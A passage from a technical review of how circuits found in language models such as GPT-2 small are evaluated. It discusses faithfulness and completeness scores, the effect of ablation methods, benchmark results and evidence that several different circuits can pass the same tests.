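$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness is thus the faithfulness of the complement, the part of the model outside the circuit. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The division makes scores comparable between tasks, though it doesn't confine them to the range from 0 to 1. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, the IOI circuit without its negative heads would have a faithfulness of $4.07 / 3.56 \approx 1.14$. (The graph completeness score, which researchers use for replacement models, is a different measure again.)

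The two kinds of completeness can give opposite results. In the earlier example, where the model needs both A and B, a circuit containing only A has B as its complement. B does nothing alone, so the circuit's normalised completeness is 0, a perfect score, even though the circuit omits B. Wang and colleagues' test gives the same circuit the worst possible gap.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test includes both of the normalised scores, but without the division. If $K$ is empty, the completeness gap is $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is faithfulness. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the gap is $|F(\emptyset) - F(M \setminus C)|$, which measures how well the complement performs. Marks and colleagues check these two cases, and Wang and colleagues also require every subset in between to pass.

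A circuit can pass the tests that ablate everything outside it or the whole circuit, yet fail when only part of it is ablated. Suppose a model needs a part X together with either A or B, and the circuit consists of X and A. The circuit scores 4, the same as the model. Its complement, B, scores 0 without X. The normalised scores are therefore 1 for the circuit and 0 for the complement, which are both perfect. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 4, because it still has X and B. The naive IOI circuit has roughly this structure, with the S-Inhibition Heads as X, the Name Mover Heads as A and the missing backup heads as B. Ablating the whole naive circuit would remove the signal that the backup heads need, so normalised completeness would probably not reveal that they are missing from the circuit.

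Normalised scores have the advantage of needing only a few measurements per circuit, which makes them practical for circuits of hundreds or thousands of units. Marks and colleagues found that feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Later work complicates this apparently strong argument for features. *RelP* (2025) introduces a way to estimate each unit's importance with less computation, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* combines it with a different choice of neurons, the activations inside each MLP instead of the MLP's output. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same task in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

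### Should completeness be a separate test?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván object that Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion includes faithfulness as the special case where $K$ is empty. An unfaithful circuit is therefore automatically incomplete, as in the third row of the table above, so its poor completeness score adds no information about what is wrong with it. They would prefer criteria that measure separate properties.

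They also show that the formulas can conflict with the ordinary meanings of "complete" and "minimal". In their example, part A does the task by itself, and the model also has two parts whose constant outputs, +1 and −1, cancel out. A circuit of A and the +1 part performs badly, so it counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 part makes it complete. The circuit with all three parts counts as minimal because removing either constant part alone ruins the output, even though removing both would do no harm. If a researcher treated the two constant parts as one unit, the same circuit would fail minimality.

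Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should include backup heads. I think it depends on what the circuit is for. A description of what GPT-2 small normally does with a prompt could leave most of them out, but anyone who wants to stop the model from naming Mary needs to know about them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness to how a circuit's parts combine. They describe a circuit as a set of gates, each with several senders and one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver requires all of its senders. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough, and in an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately to a sum.

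Most circuit searches use what Chen and colleagues call noising. They run the model on a normal prompt, swap in one activation from a corrupted prompt, and keep the connection if the output gets worse. This works at an AND gate, because losing any sender breaks the gate. At an OR gate, another sender keeps the gate on, so the output doesn't change and the search discards a connection that matters. Denoising does the reverse, running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring one normal activation at a time. This detects connections at an OR gate, which one restored sender can switch on, but misses them at an AND gate, which needs every sender. Both methods find ADDER gates.

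A search can therefore sort the connections by running both noising and denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues also derive the smallest circuit that would satisfy each criterion. Faithfulness requires every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate, while completeness requires every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. They measure completeness by how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, so the smallest circuit that satisfies it, like the half circuit described earlier, gets a perfect score despite missing connections.

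They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, and repeated searches gave more consistent results. On the IOI task, the senders of an OR gate nearly always came from the same class of heads, while an AND gate usually joined different classes. One would expect this if OR gates are backups and AND gates join successive steps of a procedure.

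However, the combined circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues admit that their contribution is mainly theoretical for now. The sorting also assumes that the two searches return circuits of matching size. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

### Scoring search methods across circuit sizes

A search method usually gives every connection in the model an importance score, and the researcher then decides where to cut the list. A generous cut-off gives a large and faithful circuit, so comparing two methods at different cut-offs would be unfair. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, deal with this by testing each method at many sizes. Let $C_k$ be the circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections and $f$ its normalised faithfulness. Their two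 scores are areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when their performance is closer to the model's. Mueller and colleagues separated these measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" to mean both doing the task well and matching the model. For example, leaving the negative heads out of the IOI circuit improves CPR because the circuit then outperforms the model, but someone who wants the whole mechanism has to include them.

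The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B. All its scores use resample ablation, with a chosen counterfactual prompt for each original. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark. Its track for finding circuits drew eight methods from three teams. These are results for the IOI task, mostly from their hidden test set:

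| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Bootstrapping and optimised selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

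Exact patching swaps one connection's activation at a time and measures the effect. The gradient estimate approximates all these effects at once, with far less computation. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods, and it led the competition on CPR. The bootstrapping entry, which led on CMD, discards connections that help on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Edin and colleagues' method, which allows for redundancy inside attention heads, has since done even better on CPR, averaging 2.13 over all tasks and models on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. Their method and EAP-IG-inputs were about equal on CMD.

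A CPR above 2 means that the circuits have, on average, more than twice the model's logit difference. Such circuits may help find the parts that support a behaviour, but they are poor copies of the model, so a record CPR does not mean record faithfulness in the usual sense.

Both areas also give most of the weight to large circuits. The benchmark tests circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and half the area lies between the two largest sizes, 50% and 100%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% and everything from 10% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.07, roughly what the leading methods get on the simpler multiple-choice questions. Any circuit that a person could read in full is probably well below 5%, so it hardly affects the score.

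Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance, to check whether each method ranks the true connections above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP-IG-inputs got 0.71. A simpler gradient estimate with mean ablation got 0.78, although its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was much worse (0.29 against 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs). Exact patching got only 0.28. One small model is weak evidence, but in this test the method with the better CMD wasn't always better at finding the real circuit.

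### Whether the circuit explains anything

A circuit can matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of *other* tasks with one search method, and by 5.4 points more with another. The circuits shared most of their parts, largely MLPs that the model seems to need for any task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied widely between prompts. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4%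 of the circuit for any one prompt.

A search that chooses which parts of a model to delete in order to score well might also construct a circuit that the original model never used. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites work in which researchers pruned vision networks with random, untrained weights into networks that perform well. The post warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance.

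Even perfect scores would not test the roles assigned to the heads, because $F(C)$ depends on which heads are in the circuit, not on their labels. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels "Name Mover" and "Duplicate Token", all three of their criteria would have given the same numbers. Their evidence for the labels comes from other experiments. For example, they fed names directly through the copying part of each Name Mover Head and found the same name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also used the circuit to design prompts that mislead the model, which is closer to a test of understanding.

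Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate interpretability separately from the ablation scores. The crowdworkers rated individual features as easier to interpret than neurons, but these ratings don't measure how the features work together. Marks and colleagues raised the cut-off for the circuit they annotated and explained, to keep the number of nodes manageable. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

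According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), this gap is general, since benchmarks such as MIB score how well a method locates a circuit, while explaining what the parts do is still mostly human work that hardly anyone benchmarks. The paper proposes a benchmark in which language model agents explain a circuit's components and how they connect.

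## Does a faithfulness score depend on how the ablation is done?

Yes, and the effect can be large. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small, reasonable changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

### Six choices

An ablation test of a circuit requires six choices:

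| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, mean, resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit | Only those outside |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
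| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two of them had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. A node test is therefore easier to pass, since it leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those the researcher never put in the circuit. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

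The score depends on which token positions are ablated, because a head can belong to a circuit at only one position. For example, the Name Mover Heads act at the last token, so a position-specific test leaves them intact there and ablates them at every other position.

There are four tests, because one can ablate or restore activations in either the circuit or its complement. The normalised completeness score ablates the circuit in a normal run, and the normalised faithfulness score ablates the complement. The other two tests work like denoising, but restore a whole set of normal activations at once. Restoring the circuit's activations should bring back the right answer, and restoring the complement's should not. Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough, but the restoring test is easier to pass because the restored signal can also travel through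 parts outside the circuit, which are still running.

### What zero, mean and resample ablation remove

Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt in the task. In the IOI task, for example, it removes any signal from that part that the next word should be a name.

Mean ablation removes what varies across the prompts used to compute the average and keeps what they have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. An average over sentences about two people and a gift still contains the signal that a name comes next, but an average over ordinary web text probably doesn't.

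Resample ablation also keeps what the prompts have in common, but it adds the details of one other prompt. A circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball shows how much this can matter. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about 33% of the time, as it would by guessing. When they resampled, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0% with resample ablation, though it did far better with mean ablation. (The researchers who found it only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

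Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with the other activations, producing a state that didn't occur in training. Researchers usually want to measure deletion, but the faithfulness score includes both effects.

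### The IOI circuit again

Miller and colleagues varied three of the six choices for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so an edge-level, position-specific test fits their hypothesis best. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit is a worse copy of the model than the 87% score suggests. In isolation, it predicts "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small does, presumably because some of the omitted connections weaken that prediction.

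The score also depends on how many prompts are used to compute the means and on the order of the names. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, and the score rises steadily with more. An average over a few prompts probably still favours the names in them. The circuit also scores higher on prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" than on the same prompts with Mary first. This fits Franco and colleagues' evidence that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms for the two orders.

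### Averages and single prompts

Let $m_i$ be the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards, but one can also divide for each prompt and then average:

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

These can disagree badly, as in this invented example with two prompts:

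| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Gap | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 600% |

The ratio of means is $4.6 / 5.1 \approx 90\%$, and the mean of ratios is 340%. The second prompt inflates the mean of ratios, even though the circuit is closer to the model there than on the first prompt. The model has almost no preference on the second prompt, so a small gap becomes a large percentage. The ratio of means avoids this because it weights each prompt's ratio by $m_i$.

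For the IOI circuit, the mean of the per-prompt faithfulness ratios is substantially higher than the ratio of the means. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and they want researchers to examine the worst case as well as the average.

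Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this spread is largely benign. They measured how far each prompt's ratio was from 1. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most prompts from one template had small errors, but one had an error of 20, even though they had searched for a separate circuit for every prompt. A circuit of just 31 connections had an error of 0.267 on that prompt, and adding connections raised it to about 80. The worst errors generally came from prompts where the model's preference was close to zero. Before dividing by that preference, they found that the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The same trends held on three tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

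This explains the extreme scores well and is a reason to prefer the ratio of means. But errors in opposite directions still cancel in that ratio, so researchers should also report the average size of the gap. Wu and colleagues are also much more concerned about differences between templates, which they attribute to the model using different circuits.

Faithfulness scores also vary with the sample of test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two scores for the same circuit can be when only that sample changes. With 200 prompts, the median gap was 5.6 percentage points. For one version of a task, the gap was about 122 points, because the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the intact one, which made the score's denominator close to zero. A lead of two or three points for one circuit over another may therefore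 be due to sampling noise.

### A known circuit with two right answers

Testing on a model whose circuit is already known might show which ablation is right. Tracr builds such models by compiling code directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model called X-Proportion, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5.

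One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the token positions from this edge, and these are the same for every input. Zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the model, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones from another input, which changes nothing, so the edge can be left out.

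An earlier benchmark by Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods based on resample ablation, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer instead, and changed two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence.

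Miller et al. (2024) conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit on its own, because the ablation partly determines the task. In the IOI task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include everything GPT-2 small needs to produce "Mary", including whatever makes it output a name at all. A circuit tested with mean ablation over similar sentences needs only the parts that choose the right name, given that the model will output one.

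### Unreliable scores or different questions?

If the ablation partly defines the task, two different scores for one circuit need not contradict each other. Some of the six choices have a correct answer for a given claim. A researcher who claims particular edges matter should ablate edges, and one who claims particular positions matter should test those positions.

This defence doesn't cover every choice, however. Researchers have no particular interest in how faithful a circuit is relative to an average over exactly seven prompts per template. The number of prompts in the average and the sample of test prompts are sources of error, which researchers should reduce or report.

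Spoofing is a harder problem because it can make a faithfulness score ambiguous even when a paper states the procedure precisely. A low score under zero ablation might mean that the circuit lacks parts the task needs, or that the zeros disrupted the parts that remained.

Li and Janson try to reduce spoofing with optimal ablation. They replace a part's activation with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

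$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x;a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when the part always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output. The constant doesn't depend on the prompt, so the ablation still removes all the information the part carried about it. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, because zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the damage from a randomly drawn value is an average of the damage from different constants.

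For the median head or MLP on the IOI task, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. On this argument, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation also gave lower losses for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling from a random IOI prompt. Its loss was only 32% lower than that of the best circuit under resampling from a matched prompt, which has the same template but different names. Many researchers call both kinds of resampling "resample ablation", but by these figures the loss with a random prompt is more than five times the loss with a matched one.

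The choice of ablation method also changes how good Wang and colleagues' circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss, so theirs looks fairly good. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since careful manual work had arguably found the important parts. That reasoning assumes the manual circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness test should check.

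Even if optimal ablation is preferable to the other methods, a faithfulness score still depends on which method is used. Because the constant in optimal ablation is fitted to the task's prompts, it can keep supplying what they all require, such as a push towards outputting a name, so the ablation can miss that part of a component's role. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of computation with some search methods, since the best constants change with every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues learn such constants for some searches, but their benchmark still scores the resulting circuits with resample ablation.

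### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Even with the ablation fixed, is 87% a good score? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, answer with statistical tests. They first set three demanding standards:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's performance.
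- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that someone added to it at random.

Two compiled Tracr circuits met all three standards, as they should. Four circuits from trained transformers did much worse. None passed equivalence. The IOI circuit came closest, but it beat GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts, and the other three managed 3% to 10%. Only a circuit for repeating earlier text, in a two-layer model, passed independence. That circuit also passed minimality, and the IOI circuit did not. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness, and about half the edges of a circuit for choosing a later year. (Their results for a fourth circuit, which completes Python documentation, are inconsistent. The main table lists it as minimal, but an appendix finds that fewer than half its edges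 clearly matter.)

The circuits did better in comparisons with random sets of edges. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits also damaged the model more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen edges outside that circuit.

These comparisons give a score a reference point, but their results also depend on the choice of ablation. For the IOI and later-year circuits, resampling the whole model did *less* damage than resampling the circuit alone, which didn't happen with zero ablation. A likely reason is that a fully resampled model processes the other prompt coherently, while a partly resampled one combines information from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit, and warn that inferences can differ significantly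 between experimental setups.

### What researchers do now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different ablation methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation, with zero ablation as an extra check. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, uses resample ablation. Li and Subramani use zero ablation. Several groups now repeat their tests with a second method, which gives some idea of when the choice matters.

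When researchers ablated a small circuit and left the rest of the model alone, the choice of ablation method mostly didn't change the results. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the original method, and none of their conclusions changed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. Ablating the responsible heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt.

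Ablating everything outside the circuit is riskier because it replaces most of the model. Under mean ablation, the circuits that *Circuit Condensation* found for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges ablated. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, for several languages, a comparison set of heads scored higher than the circuit under zero ablation, although removing those heads did much less harm than removing the circuit.

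The choice of ablation can also reverse a finding. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying rare or common tokens worked slightly better on the kind of token they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. Their evidence for a shared core also depends on the ablation method, since the core's accuracy under mean ablation was at most 0.5% in the models with at least 410 million parameters.

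Papers do not yet routinely report how much faithfulness scores vary across prompts. Wu and colleagues study this variation directly, but the main scores in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* are still ratios of averages, which hide it.

Some researchers accept a weaker test because the stronger one is too hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a reasonable compromise, but concedes that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, the explanation determines which activations can be swapped in. If a researcher claims that a part only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for any other should leave the output unchanged. A wrong claim about what the part does can therefore fail the test, even if the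 part belongs in the circuit.

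## If several different circuits pass the tests, which one explains the model?

An ablation test measures how well one circuit performs, but not whether a different circuit would perform equally well. Recent experiments have found different circuits that do, sometimes with hardly any connections in common. Some of these circuits seem to implement the same mechanism with different wiring, and others may exploit weaknesses in the test, but passing the usual tests does not guarantee that a circuit is the only one that can pass them.

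### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find circuits for the same task that overlap as little as possible. (This is a different Chen from the one who sorted connections into AND and OR gates.) They started from DiscoGP, a search method that gives every edge $e$ in the model a trainable score $l_e$ and uses gradient descent to decide which edges to keep. The training objective favours circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave a complement that can't do the task. After finding one circuit $R$, they repeated the search with an extra penalty:

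$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search becomes more likely to keep edge $e$. The new circuit can still include edges from $R$, but each one adds to the penalty.

On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, this produced the following pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
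|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On the other tasks, overlaps ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91.3% accurate. Those tasks include completing Python documentation and several grammar tests, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing".

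Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. The 20 circuits for the John and Mary task had about 930 edges each and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. On the other tasks, between 9 and 37 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core.

The figure of 11 is weaker evidence against a common core than it seems, because adding runs can only shrink the set of edges they all share. If each search had picked 930 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges at random, three circuits would have shared less than one edge on average. When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 edges alone, accuracy was over 90%, which suggests that there is a common core. Circuits A and B also overlap more than they would by chance. Despite the penalty, they share about twice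 as many edges as the 46 expected for two random circuits of their sizes. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

### Does GPT-2 small use both circuits?

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are unlike backup heads, because they are active in normal operation and each supports the task independently.

The complement scores make it doubtful that circuits A and B are independent routes to the answer. Removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if B were independent, the model should still do well. Instead, its accuracy drops to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, in which case A and B look more like variants of one mechanism. Or perhaps B works only when the rest of the model contributes nothing, in which case its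 perfect score is poor evidence about its role in the intact model.

### What the low overlap depends on

Chen and colleagues mostly used zero ablation, and their results with an older search method, ACDC, suggest that the type of ablation affects how consistent the circuits are across runs. ACDC removes edges one at a time, working back from the output. They varied only the order in which it visited attention heads within a layer. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, 29% of the edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run (174 of 608). With zero ablation, 4% did (302 of 6,951).

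Zero ablation is a strict test in one respect, because it removes all contributions from outside the circuit. But a search over 32,500 edges might find combinations that work only in the unusual states that zero ablation creates.

The accuracy score is also easy to satisfy. A circuit gets a prompt right if it makes "Mary" more probable than "John", even if it makes both names very improbable. Two circuits with perfect accuracy could therefore have very different logit differences, and the rest of their output need not resemble GPT-2 small's.

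The training objective also greatly affects how much circuits from different runs overlap. Edge Pruning, another search based on gradient descent, can train a circuit either to choose the right answer or to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the John and Mary task, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 with the first objective and 0.340 with the second. The number of edges found in every run rose from 35 to 226 with the second objective. For Python documentation, the minimum overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

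Chen and colleagues think the broader objective makes the search look more stable than it is, because it keeps edges unrelated to the task. Their objection is reasonable if the question is only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. If the question is how the model produces its output, the broader objective is the better test, and it removes much of the variety among the circuits. Even so, an overlap of 0.340 means that about two thirds of the edges in the pair belong to only one circuit.

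Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect rivals. Suppose that the effects of edges on the output simply add up. There are so many possible circuits that some of them must have nearly the same total effect. In their proof, this is certain for circuits with $s$ edges out of $E$ (here the number of edges) if

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

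where $B$ is the largest effect one edge can have, $\delta$ is the difference one is willing to ignore, and $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs compared on each. The left side counts circuits and the right side counts distinguishable results. A further condition ensures that two of the matching circuits have few edges in common.

Since $D$ is an exponent, testing more prompts or more outputs makes such coincidences much harder to guarantee. This fits the Edge Pruning result, where comparing the whole vocabulary left less room for different circuits. The proof also assumes that the pruned circuits stay close to the full model's outputs, so it doesn't show that either of two matching circuits is faithful.

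### A circuit of three edges

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task. They found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The edge into the head supplies only what the head copies, not the signals that determine where it attends.

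Wang and colleagues classed this head as a Negative Name Mover Head. In the intact model it mostly attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, so it works against the right answer. It probably gives the right answer here because, with no information about where to attend, it spreads its attention about evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more. If this is right, the three edges pass because of both zero ablation and the two-way choice, and they reveal little about how GPT-2 small normally does the task.

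Removing any one of these edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none of them is necessary. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is hard to explain because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mix of prompts. It found good circuits when they searched separately on prompts that name Mary first and prompts that name John first. They take this as evidence that the three edges are needed only when one treats the two name orders as a single task. However, each separate task is easier, because if the right answer is always the name that came first, a circuit can pick that name without detecting that "John" is repeated.

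### Networks small enough to try every explanation

In a large model, rival circuits could always be the result of a poor search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by using networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They trained small MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An explanation had to identify the logic gates the network implements and the neurons that implement them.

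They tested two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then interpret its neurons. Wang and colleagues did roughly this. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both", and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps.

The second strategy uses interchange interventions. Suppose some neurons are meant to represent "*a* or *b*". The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces those neurons' activations with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the prediction is always correct, the algorithm has an interchange accuracy of 1.

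Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to explain an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and neither led to a single explanation. When they looked for circuits first, they found many that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. When they started with algorithms, both of the ones they tested had perfect interchange accuracy, and each matched more than one part of the network.

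One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if outputs above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if it was also consistent with the next step of the computation. This rules out some interpretations but evidently not all.

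XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few facts to fit. A language model can be tested on far more prompts, but it also has far more parts from which to build rival explanations. The study therefore proves that these standards don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how many rivals to expect in GPT-2 small.

### Different edges, same mechanism

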